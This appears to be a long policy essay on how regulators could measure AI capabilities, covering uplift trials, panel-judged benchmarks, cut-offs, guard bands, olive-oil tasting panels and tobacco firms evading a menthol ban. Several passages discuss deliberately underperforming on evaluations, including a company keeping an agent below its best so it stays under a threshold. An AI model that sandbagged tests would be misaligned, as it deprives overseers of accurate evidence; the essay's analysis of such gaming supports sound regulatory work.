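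That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks and 80% on three others, and all ten would take equally long without it, the average saving is 27.5%. If a developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving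 will be 5%.

A regulator can avoid some of this by setting the tasks itself, which METR is also considering. Participants then can't withhold the tasks where AI helps most, but the tasks may be less like their real work. The cheaper alternatives are considerably weaker. In February 2026, METR tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 records of seven of its staff using an AI coding tool. An AI judge guessed how long each task would have taken without the tool. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. Surveys are also cheap, but METR said in a May 2026 survey report that their most serious problem is that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

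### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies already use uplift to define some of their own thresholds. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that lets them create a known threat. The help is measured against what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two similar thresholds. The lower was significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using weapons of mass destruction. The higher was a substantial boost to state programmes that already have expert teams.

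None of these definitions contains a number, so no trial result automatically crosses the threshold. The closest thing to a precedent is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's own trials had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the decision. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but did not conclude that it had.

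The burden of proof can determine whether a company must apply safeguards. Suppose that "significant help" means doubling a novice's chance of success on a typical task. The laboratory trial's estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which neither proves a doubling nor rules one out. The company would therefore have to apply safeguards if the rule requires them until someone rules out a doubling, but not if it requires them only once someone proves one.

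It also matters who counts as a novice. Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biology-related fields, while the ten in the computer-based study had no scientific background. The researchers considered both groups novices, but someone with a philosophy degree probably lacks the basic technical background that the frameworks describe.

### Are novices the right people to test?

One objection to these thresholds is that uplift to novices is a late signal. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they may benefit from a new ability well before novices do. By the time a novice can complete a dangerous project with AI, people with partial training may have been using it for a year or two to get past the one step they couldn't manage. Attackers also haven't always been novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo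 subway in 1995, had members with postgraduate scientific training.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 100 million people would contain 100 of them, while its 100,000 trained biologists would include 0.1 on average. Help that reaches everyone could therefore add more danger than help that only experts can use, even if each novice is much less likely to succeed. With these numbers, the two groups would add equal danger if an expert were 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. Nobody has good figures for how many people want to cause mass death or how much more likely experts are to succeed, and the calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause it.

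It is also uncertain whether experts benefit first. The developers METR studied were experts, and early-2025 AI slowed them down at work they already did well. In the computer-based study, novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the study did not measure how much AI would have helped them.

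The late-signal argument is strong enough that a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse should test people with partial training as well as beginners. Experts differ so much that two randomly chosen groups of 20 could easily be unequal in skill. A crossover design deals with this by giving each expert two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order, and comparing that person's two results. This works only if the tasks are equally hard and the first doesn't teach people how to do the second.

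### What can go wrong in a trial

Researchers who run uplift trials know the trials' weaknesses. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these researchers in the summer of 2025, mostly at universities and independent research institutes. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants.

A company can change its model at any time during a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. One interviewee had seen the same model start to refuse more requests after an update. If everyone gets the change at once, the comparison between the arms stays fair, but the result applies to a mixture of models. If only some people get it, the comparison becomes less fair. Hong and colleagues added two new models during the laboratory trial, the second four days before the end. A regulator could require the company to provide a frozen version,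 though the company may have already replaced that version by the time a long trial ends.

Control groups in AI studies can cheat far more easily than those in drug trials, who usually have no way to get the drug. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, a ratio of 3. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 14% and the ratio falls to 2.1. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the computers and the network, and only four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to using AI. Other researchers let participants confess afterwards without losing their pay. Paying for success makes participants more like determined attackers, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. As AI spreads into ordinary tools, it becomes harder to decide what the control group should be allowed to use.

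People also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, yet 40% of those with AI never gave a model a picture. More practice might have helped, although participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. One of the interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it in a few years. A regulator that cares about future use could test trained users, and should say that it did.

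Participants always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. A trial also covers only the route to harm that the researchers chose, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Finally, a regulator may never see some of the evidence. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Another interviewee complained that companies' reports on their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is weapons, but a regulator can insist on seeing the full design and results in confidence. Without that power, a threshold based on trials would be very hard to enforce.

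### Letting a panel judge the finished work

The other way to measure usefulness doesn't need a control arm. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as an animated advertisement or an architect's floor plan. A professional had already completed each one, in a median time of 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files. Three evaluators then independently compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

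Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Pasfield's proposal to certify AI products relies on such schemes, so it would probably need an overall verdict too.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

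Some of the early increase came from how the test was set up. For the mid-2026 test, the Center for AI Safety gave agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised drafts until the work improved. It allowed most models $50 per project but Fable 5 $150, because it costs more to run. A legal threshold would have to specify these conditions, since the same model might pass with $150 and fail with $10.

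A rule should also specify what happens when a test is incomplete. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reported an early score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the other models. Calculating the best and worst possible scores is a simple way to check whether missing data could change a verdict.

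### How well the judges agree

Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, random evaluators would agree only about half the time, so 94.4% agreement would be much better evidence. When the evaluators had to say which of two AI agents had done better, or call it a tie, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

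*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, gives a more realistic idea of how much experts disagree. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI and by a professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. They rated 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

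If every comparison has a right answer and experts make independent mistakes, agreement of 71% means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. The 92% figure is probably too optimistic, because experts in the same field are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Even when the labels are hidden, judges may be able to tell which work is the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. An expert who dislikes AI could recognise its work and mark it down. The risk is greater in the Remote Labor Index, where the evaluators know which work is the professional's.

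Automated judges are attractive because a human expert takes about an hour per comparison. OpenAI's automated judge agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons. One of them agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

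But similar agreement on single tasks doesn't guarantee a correct total. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human one, at about 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human panel | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If the legal threshold were 15%, both models would be over it according to the AI judge but well under it according to human judges. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished, which a judge could only discover by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a regulator could use an AI judge for screening here too.

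FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition, applies a similar standard to software. A change to a program passes if the people who maintain the project would accept it into their code. This is stricter than checking whether the program runs, because maintainers also reject working code that is hard to read or maintain. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a second version of the test, according to Anthropic.

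### What each method could support in law

An uplift trial is suited to a rule about what a system enables people to do. The American state laws described earlier exclude information that people could get in similar form from other public sources, and the most direct way to test for that is to compare against a control group with ordinary internet access. A panel that judges finished work can't make this comparison because it doesn't see what people would have managed without the system.

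The drawback is the size of the trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, a study needs about 350 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). At 156 hours per person, testing one generation of models would take nearly 110,000 hours of participants' time. If 30% succeed without AI, about 43 people per arm are enough to detect a doubling. A regulator can therefore run a much smaller trial by measuring an intermediate step that more people reach, provided it can show that the step is a real obstacle to the harm.

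A panel that judges finished work suits a rule about what a system can do by itself, such as a duty that applies once agents can replace contractors in some trade. It is much easier to repeat, because the regulator can keep the projects secret, give the same ones to each new model and pay evaluators for a few hundred hours. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the model would clearly exceed a threshold of 30% but might not exceed one of 40%.

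The score applies only to work like the projects in the test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI can take over a whole profession. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. One of the six was Claude Fable 5.2, the model that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects.

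For work on a computer, testing an agent alone and testing novices who use it may give similar results. If a novice can hand a whole project to an agent and get back something an expert would accept, the agent's score is a fair estimate of what the novice can achieve with it. A regulator could then measure once how often novices succeed without AI, and afterwards test only the agents. This approach does not work when someone has to do part of the work by hand, so a rule about laboratory skills would still require testing people in a laboratory. It also assumes that the agent performs as well as it can, and a company that wants to stay under a threshold may not want it to.

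## Choosing the cut-off and the rule for deciding

Testing an AI agent on more freelance projects makes its score more precise, but doesn't determine whether a regulator's threshold should be 30% or 50%. That depends on whether it is worse to set a low cut-off and burden some systems that would have done no harm, or to set a high one and exempt some that will do harm.

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which writes model rules for measuring instruments, published *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) as a guide to testing products against limits. The guide does not cover how to choose a limit, which it treats as a business or policy decision.

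### Where the number comes from

A regulator can set the cut-off by comparing the harm a rule would prevent with the cost of complying with it. Suppose the rule requires an announcement that a telephone voice is synthetic if callers would take it for a person. The announcements would cost €2 million a year, the voices handle a million calls a year, and each deceived caller suffers harm worth €10. If a share s of callers are deceived, the harm is s × €10 million a year, which exceeds the cost of the announcements when s is above 20%. The cut-off should therefore be 20%, even though four in five callers would notice that the voice is artificial. If the harm per deceived caller were €4, the cut-off would be 50%.

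The €10 is a guess, but once the regulator publishes it, others can dispute it. The approach works much less well for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows how much a rise in novices' success rate changes the chance of an attack.

Another approach is to ask people what they will accept. In *Acceptance Levels for Image Quality Factors*, Wueller (2026) wanted to find the lowest light at which a camera still takes acceptable pictures, which requires a limit for each kind of flaw. The participants were 23 image quality experts and 16 people with no imaging experience. Wueller then repeated the experiment, using different pictures and questions, with 27 people who had worked with security cameras.

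*From Measurements to Perception* (2026), from Image Engineering, the company Wueller founded, describes the method. The researchers made series of pictures in which only one thing changed: resolution, noise, exposure, texture or colour saturation. Participants judged when the pictures stopped being acceptable. The security specialists tolerated much greater flaws than photographic uses allow, provided they could still identify people and number plates.

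A regulator of synthetic voices should expect the cut-off to depend on purpose too. Callers might not mind an unannounced synthetic voice that reads out train times, but object to one that sells them insurance. If half of callers object to a voice at one level of realism and a tenth object at a lower level, someone still has to decide whose objections count before setting the cut-off. The choice of judges also matters, because a voice-cloning company's customers may accept things that the people they phone would not. Changing one flaw at a time also can't show whether several small flaws are acceptable together.

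When neither harm nor acceptance gives a usable number, a regulator can ask experts for one in a structured way, as examination boards often do with the Angoff method. Each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The board averages each expert's estimates to get that expert's pass mark, then averages the experts' pass marks to set its own.

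For the boiler trial in the previous section, the experts could imagine a chatbot that only just makes beginners capable enough to worry about, and estimate how many beginners would complete each repair with its help. Suppose five experts estimate 24%, 30%, 31%, 35% and 50%. The average is 34%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 46%, so five different experts could easily have set a different legal threshold. Boards often show the experts some real results and let them discuss and revise their estimates. This usually brings the estimates closer together, though that may be because one confident expert persuaded the others. The method is also harder to use for AI than for exams, because nobody has seen many chatbots that are only just dangerous, whereas teachers have met plenty of students who only just passed.

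### What a vote of fifteen people can decide

Some rules skip the score and let the panel vote. Suppose that 15 members of the public listen to a voice, each says whether it sounds like a person, and the majority decides. If 60% of the population would say "yes", the panel should say "yes" too. The probability that it says "no" is the probability of seven or fewer "yes" votes:

P(no) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 7

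Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 15. The sum is about 0.21, so the panel gets the public's opinion wrong about one time in five. A panel of 101 gets it wrong about 2% of the time. If only 55% of the public is on the "yes" side, a panel of 15 is wrong 35% of the time and a panel of 101 is wrong 16% of the time.

A simple majority is a cut-off of 50%, and regulators do not have to use it. The table gives the chance that a panel of 15 returns "yes" under three voting rules.

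| Share of the public that would say "yes" | At least 4 votes needed | At least 8 | At least 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 91% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 79% | 9% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 65% |

A regulator who wants to catch voices that deceive even 40% of people should require four votes. If the aim is to send somebody to prison, the regulator should require twelve or more and accept that many convincing voices will get through. Choosing a bare majority because it sounds neutral would be a mistake in both cases.

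A majority verdict also doesn't show how close the vote was. Eight votes out of 15 produce the same verdict as 15 out of 15, but with eight, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who would vote the same way runs from 27% to 79%. The regulator should therefore publish the count. The calculations assume that the laboratory draws its raters at random from the public and that they vote independently, so a panel made up of friends of the engineer who built the voice would be less reliable.

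### Guard bands and the burden of doubt

Suppose the regulator sets the cut-off for the voice rule at 50%, and a laboratory plays the voice to 200 callers, once each. The standard error of the result is about 3.5 percentage points, so if the measured share is 51%, the true share could easily be 48%.

The simplest rule is for the laboratory to compare the result with the limit and ignore the uncertainty. OIML's guide calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". If the result is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50%.

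The alternative is a guard band, a gap between the legal limit and the result that triggers the verdict. OIML gives the example of a speed radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the limit is 100 kilometres an hour and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke it, they should issue a ticket only at about 107 or above. The public bears the risk of a wrong verdict here, because some drivers who were speeding go free. A guard band on the other side of the limit puts that risk on whoever is being tested. For example, a factory might reject any part that measures just under the maximum size, although some of the rejected parts are fine.

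For the voice, a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, or 5.8 points, gives these chances that the duty to announce applies:

| Who bears the doubt | Duty applies from | True share 45% | True share 50% | True share 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 44.2% | 59% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Both (no guard band) | 50% | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| The public | 55.8% | 0.1% | 5% | 41% |

The regulator can set the width of the band by comparing the harm each mistake would do. If wrongly exempting a voice does nine times as much harm as wrongly covering one, the regulator should apply the duty whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the true share is at least 50%. With 200 callers, the duty would apply when the measured share is above about 45.5%.

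If the rule only requires a spoken announcement, a doubtful result should probably count against the company, because the announcement is a small burden and the company can make the voice sound less human. For a ban or a criminal penalty, the state should have to show that the voice is clearly over the limit. A middle course is to let a doubtful result trigger another test instead of a penalty. OIML describes a screening test for a banned growth hormone in livestock that works this way. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a sample that measures 2.37 or more is treated as suspect and goes on to a confirmation test.

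Whoever bears the doubt has a reason to pay for a more precise measurement. With 800 callers, the guard band shrinks to 2.9 points. If the company bears the doubt and its voice deceives 45% of callers, the larger panel raises the company's chance of exemption from 41% to about 88%.

A guard band based only on the number of callers will be too narrow if laboratories disagree, as the odour laboratories do. If their results differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined uncertainty is √(3.5² + 5²), or 6.1 points, and the band should be about 10 points wide. Quadrupling the panel at one laboratory would then narrow the band only to about 9 points.

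(A guard band comes on top of any equivalence margin. In the earlier test of video clips, the margin put the limit at 55% correct and the laboratory needed 52.2% or less, so the guard band was 2.8 points.)

### How a panel grades olive oil

Olive oil is the only food for which EU law explicitly requires a tasting, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026). Since 1991, the result has helped determine whether a producer may call an oil "extra virgin", the most expensive grade.

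The International Olive Council (IOC), an intergovernmental body, writes the tasting method, and the EU has adopted nearly all of it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024) reproduces a draft revision of the method. A panel has 8 to 12 tasters, and a panel leader selects, trains and monitors them. They taste in booths, preferably between ten o'clock and noon, after fasting for at least an hour. Each taster gets about 15 millilitres of oil at 28 °C in a covered glass marked only with a code.

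The taster smells the oil, takes a small sip, spreads it around the mouth and draws in air to carry the aroma to the back of the nose. Then the taster marks the strength of each sensation on a 10-centimetre line. There are lines for defects such as rancid, musty, fusty and winey, and for three good qualities (fruity, bitter and pungent). Tasters should assess at most four oils in a session and do at most three sessions a day, eating a slice of apple between oils to clear the mouth.

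The panel leader takes the median of the tasters' marks for each sensation. Two medians then fix the grade, under the limits in European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2104* (2022):

| Grade | Median of the strongest defect | Median of fruitiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | above 0.0 |
| Virgin | no more than 3.5 | above 0.0 |
| Lampante, which needs refining before people can eat it | above 3.5, or lower if fruitiness is 0.0 | any |

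The oil also has to pass chemical tests, and failing a single one is enough to lose the grade.

A median is the middle mark, so one unusual taster can't move it far. But a median of 0.0 means that more than half the tasters marked the defect at zero. The line between extra virgin and virgin is therefore close to a majority vote on each defect, and a panel can miss a defect that most qualified tasters would notice. If 60% of them would notice that an oil is rancid, a panel of nine will miss it about 27% of the time.

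Taking a separate median for each defect can pass an oil that most tasters found defective. Suppose that four of nine tasters find an oil rancid, another four find it musty and the ninth finds nothing wrong. Both medians are zero, so the oil counts as free of defects, although eight of the nine tasters found one. The panel leader can ask tasters to look again at anomalous marks, but the formula doesn't correct for the problem. A regulator who asks raters to report separate flaws in a video should also ask them whether they think the video is fake.

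### The limit on disagreement

The IOC doesn't accept a median if the tasters disagree too much. The panel leader calculates the robust coefficient of variation:

CVr = 100 × s* / median, where s* = 1.25 × IQR / (1.35 × √N)

IQR, the interquartile range, is the width of the middle half of the marks, and N is the number of tasters. In the IOC's worked example, eight tasters give marks from 1.2 to 2.4. The median is 1.75, the IQR is 0.7 and s* is 0.23, so CVr is 13%. If CVr exceeds 20%, either for the defect that decides the grade or for fruitiness, the panel has to taste the oil again in another session.

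A panel for AI systems could usefully copy this safeguard, but the formula divides by the median, so it is undefined when a defect's median is zero, as it is for every extra virgin oil. A panel in which five tasters notice no defect and four find the oil badly rancid would therefore pass the check on defects.

### Do the limits already allow for error?

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2105* (2022), inspectors compare olive oil results directly with the limits, without a guard band, on the grounds that the limits already "take into account the repeatability and reproducibility" of the methods. An older EU text, *Procedure for the organoleptic assessment and classification of virgin olive oil*, described the limits as "absolute" for the same reason. The IOC's method still contains that wording, but the EU has left that part out and relies on its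 own text.

Building an allowance into a limit moves the limit but doesn't make oils near it any easier to grade. Under the IOC's formula, a median of 3.5 with the largest permitted disagreement has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1 to 4.9. An oil that scores 3.6 is legally lampante, but the panel can't reliably distinguish it from one that scores 3.4. A limit of 0.0 has no obvious allowance, except perhaps that the median stays at 0.0 when only a minority of tasters notice a defect.

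An allowance of this kind avoids arguments over each result. A regulator that uses one should publish the limit it would have chosen with a perfect test, the allowance it added and which side the allowance favours, because nobody can check the allowance without this information.

### The right to a second and third opinion

What the EU offers producers instead is an appeal. The rules, as amended in 2024, work like this:

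1. If one approved panel confirms the grade on the label, the oil passes the tasting.
2. If the panel doesn't confirm it, the company can ask for two counter-assessments by other approved panels. At least one must come from the country that produced the oil, if that country is in the EU.
3. Each of these panels tastes the oil in two separate sessions. If the two results differ by more than their uncertainty allows, the panel has to taste it twice more. The final figure is the average of two consistent results.
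4. The oil passes if both panels confirm the grade. Otherwise it fails, even if the panels found different defects, and the company pays for the counter-assessments.

If each panel independently confirms a given oil with probability q, the chance that the oil passes is q + (1 − q)q². With an appeal, an oil that a panel would confirm 80% of the time passes 93% of the time, and one that a panel would confirm 20% of the time passes 23% of the time. The appeal therefore reverses most unlucky failures of good oils but helps few bad ones. The limit of two retests prevents a company from asking for more until some panel agrees.

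The procedure slightly favours the producer, because only failures get a second look and a lucky pass stands. But the sampling rules can work against the producer. When inspectors check whether a large batch is uniform, they may take six or more samples, and the whole batch fails if any sample does. If each sample independently had a 95% chance of passing, six would all pass only 74% of the time before any appeal. A regulator who tests many clips from one video generator must likewise decide whether one bad result is enough to fail the system.

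### How far olive oil panels agree

Companies that bottle olive oil complain of "legal insecurity" because they label an oil with the grade one panel gave it, and an inspector's panel may later grade it differently and expose them to a penalty. eComercio Agrario's *The test panel on the categorization of virgin olive oils* describes a study that Spanish packers commissioned from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2013. The study used 500 samples and 15 official panels, which disagreed about 27.3% of the oils. When a panel received the same oil at two different times, it changed its verdict in 11% of cases. These figures deserve some caution, because the packers wanted to show that the method was subjective and some of the oil may have deteriorated between tastings.

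Researchers have also reached opposite conclusions. *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels* (Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues, 2020) disputes an earlier study in which nine IOC-recognised panels assessed 16 commercial oils. The earlier study found that the method worked well for extremely good oils but not for common commercial ones, and recommended reserving it for special products such as oils with a protected designation of origin.

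Barbieri and colleagues had a much larger sample of 334 oils from two harvests. Six panels from Germany, Croatia, France, Italy, Slovenia and Turkey graded them. The researchers counted an oil as classified if at least four of the six panels agreed on its grade and the panels agreed sufficiently on its main characteristics. They classified 289 oils (87%) after the first assessment. The panels then received reference oils to help them recognise defects and judge their strength, and reassessed the other 45 oils without knowing what they had disagreed about. This raised the number of classified oils to 329.

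The result supports using several panels together more than relying on one. If each panel independently chose the right grade 80% of the time, at least four of six would choose it for 90% of oils. Yet a company's oil can fail on one panel's verdict, unless the company appeals. The panels in the study also varied a lot. One gave a defect score within 1.4 points of the consensus for only 25 of 48 oils, while another did so for 18 of 19. When the researchers secretly sent the panels three pairs of identical samples, three of the six panels exceeded the repeatability limits on one pair.

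The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found problems with borderline oils, and a sample with many clearly good and clearly bad oils will produce more agreement than a sample of ordinary supermarket bottles. Barbieri and colleagues' reassessments suggest that shared references can resolve many disputes. This gives an AI regulator reason to provide every laboratory with the same training clips and to send close cases to several panels from the start.

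In official EU checks between 2018 and 2023, 93% of chemical analyses found that the olive oil complied, but only 68% of tastings did. The tasting has the same legal force as the chemical analysis, although the European Court of Auditors calls it inherently subjective. Tasters can detect faults that the chemical tests miss, so the gap doesn't prove that they were wrong. Inspectors also deliberately pick risky products, so the results don't mean that a third of all olive oil is mislabelled.

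Many failures have innocent causes. The auditors could attribute about a third of the mismatches between an oil and its grade to deterioration over time, which heat and light accelerate. The European Commission acknowledged in a draft of the 2024 changes, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2105* (2024), that poor transport or storage can cause the defects. Under the final rules, when an extra virgin oil fails the defect limit, national authorities report it to one another as non-compliance unless they suspect deliberate deception. The cut-off is still 0.0, but a company whose oil fails is no longer presumed to have cheated, which meets part of the packers' complaint that people treated disagreements between tasters as fraud.

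## How firms can game a panel

Any company whose sales depend on a panel's verdict has a reason to influence it. A company wants its product to impress the judges under a quality threshold, such as the one for extra virgin olive oil, but to look weak under a danger threshold, which imposes duties on systems above a certain level of ability. Some companies will want to impress their customers and look weak to the panel. For example, customers pay for a telephone voice that callers mistake for a person, but a rule that requires such voices to disclose that they are artificial gives the seller a reason to make the voice sound robotic during the test.

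A company can manipulate the product, the samples that reach the panel, the raters, or the rule. The tobacco industry responded to the EU's menthol ban mostly by manipulating the product and the rule.

### Selling menthol without a "menthol flavour"

The ban took effect on 20 May 2020, before there was an approved test for a characterising flavour. The advisory panel had a method ready that June, but nobody could use it officially until the European Commission approved it in *Commission Decision of 11 March 2021* (2021), almost ten months after the ban began.

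Japan Tobacco International introduced 66 new products in the months around the start of the ban, according to *Japan Tobacco International making a mint by circumventing menthol cigarette ban*, a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The packs didn't mention menthol, but many were green or blue. Reporters bought three varieties in Romania and had a research institute in Milan test them. All three had far more menthol than normal cigarettes. This didn't prove a breach of the directive, because it sets no maximum amount of menthol.

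JTI said that it had reduced the menthol to comply with the law and was confident that its products had no characterising flavour. But The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Impossible to enforce'* (2021) quotes an email in which the company told British officials that there was "no mandatory or official testing method" for checking this. That was a fair point, but the lack of an official test also made JTI's confidence very weak evidence that its products complied.

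Governments struggled to respond. Sweden referred 21 varieties of JTI cigarette to the Commission in June 2020. Under EU rules, once one country has opened a procedure on a product, the others must suspend theirs and wait for the result. The rule is meant to prevent conflicting verdicts, but it let one slow case hold up investigations across Europe. JTI cited the rule when health agencies asked questions. Meanwhile, the Commission was telling governments that enforcement was up to them (*Menthol tobacco ban must be enforced by each member state, Brussels says*, The Irish Times). In November 2021 the Swedish case was still open and the cigarettes were still on sale.

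The delay was valuable to JTI, whose new lines had British sales of more than £1 billion in the year after the ban, according to an estimate cited by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A Hungarian consumer protection authority fined the company almost $500,000, and JTI appealed.

In March 2022 Italy's customs agency, acting alone, banned two JTI brands, Camel Activate and Winston Expand. JTI sued, and the Regional Administrative Court of Lazio annulled the ban that September in *JTI v. ADM Customs Agency* (2022). The agency had relied on tests from February 2021, a month before the Commission approved the official method. Its laboratory had assessed six sensory attributes in one stage, whereas the official method used 51 attributes and two stages. The agency had also failed to send its draft decision to the Commission and the other member states and then wait four weeks.

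The court accepted that an early, simpler test was a reasonable way to decide whether to open a case. But it held that the approved method was binding, so the agency should have repeated the tests before it banned anything. The judges didn't find that the cigarettes were legal, and they left the agency free to try again, but it appealed instead. By then JTI had put two other brands on the market with the same names and similar packs, according to OCCRP's *Big Tobacco, Italy in Court After Ban on Menthol Cigarettes* (2022). The company's lawyer said these contained no menthol, then corrected this to "very minimal quantities".

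An AI regulator should have an approved test before the duty begins, because every month without one favours companies that are already selling their products. It also has to define what counts as the same product. A verdict on a video generator means little if the company can replace the model and keep the name, or change a few settings, call it a new product and start the procedure again.

### Moving the product outside the rule

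The ban covered cigarettes and rolling tobacco, so companies sold menthol in other forms. JTI launched menthol cigarillos, which were exempt. Researchers at the University of Bath took one apart and found that its only notable difference from a cigarette was a wrapper made of tobacco leaf instead of white paper. Imperial Tobacco sold a 25-pence menthol "flavour card" that smokers could slip into an ordinary pack. The ban applied to such accessories only if the company sold them inside the cigarette pack. According to Tobacco Tactics, Imperial told the trade press in 2021 that it was selling 900,000 packs of cards a week.

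Slides from the European Commission's *Expert Group on Tobacco Policy meeting* (2021) report no compliance problems with fruit or candy flavours, but describe the situation after the menthol ban as more complex, with circumvention through other product categories and "paraphernalia".

The directive did let the Commission close one of these gaps. It exempted heated tobacco, but the Commission could end the exemption after a "substantial change of circumstances", for instance if heated tobacco sales rose by at least 10% in at least five countries and exceeded 2.5% of all tobacco sales. EU sales rose from 0.9 billion sticks in 2018 to 19.7 billion in 2020, though flavour was only one possible reason. The Commission ended the exemption in 2022, and countries had to apply the ban from October 2023. Two companies in the British American Tobacco (BAT) group argued that the Commission had exceeded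 its powers, but the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the change in *PJ Carroll Company and Nicoventures Trading v. Ireland* (2025), according to Tobacco Control Laws' *PJ Carroll and Nicoventures Trading v. Minister of Health*. Closing the gap took about three years, even with a trigger written into the law. Tobacco Tactics reports that companies had by then launched flavoured sticks made from other leaves, including rooibos tea, with added nicotine.

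A firm could sell a video generator whose faces look slightly waxy and a separate "skin enhancer" that fixes them. Neither product would exceed the threshold alone. A regulator could test generators together with commonly used add-ons, but ten generators and twenty add-ons make 200 combinations. It would also have to decide whether a company is responsible for an add-on that somebody else sells.

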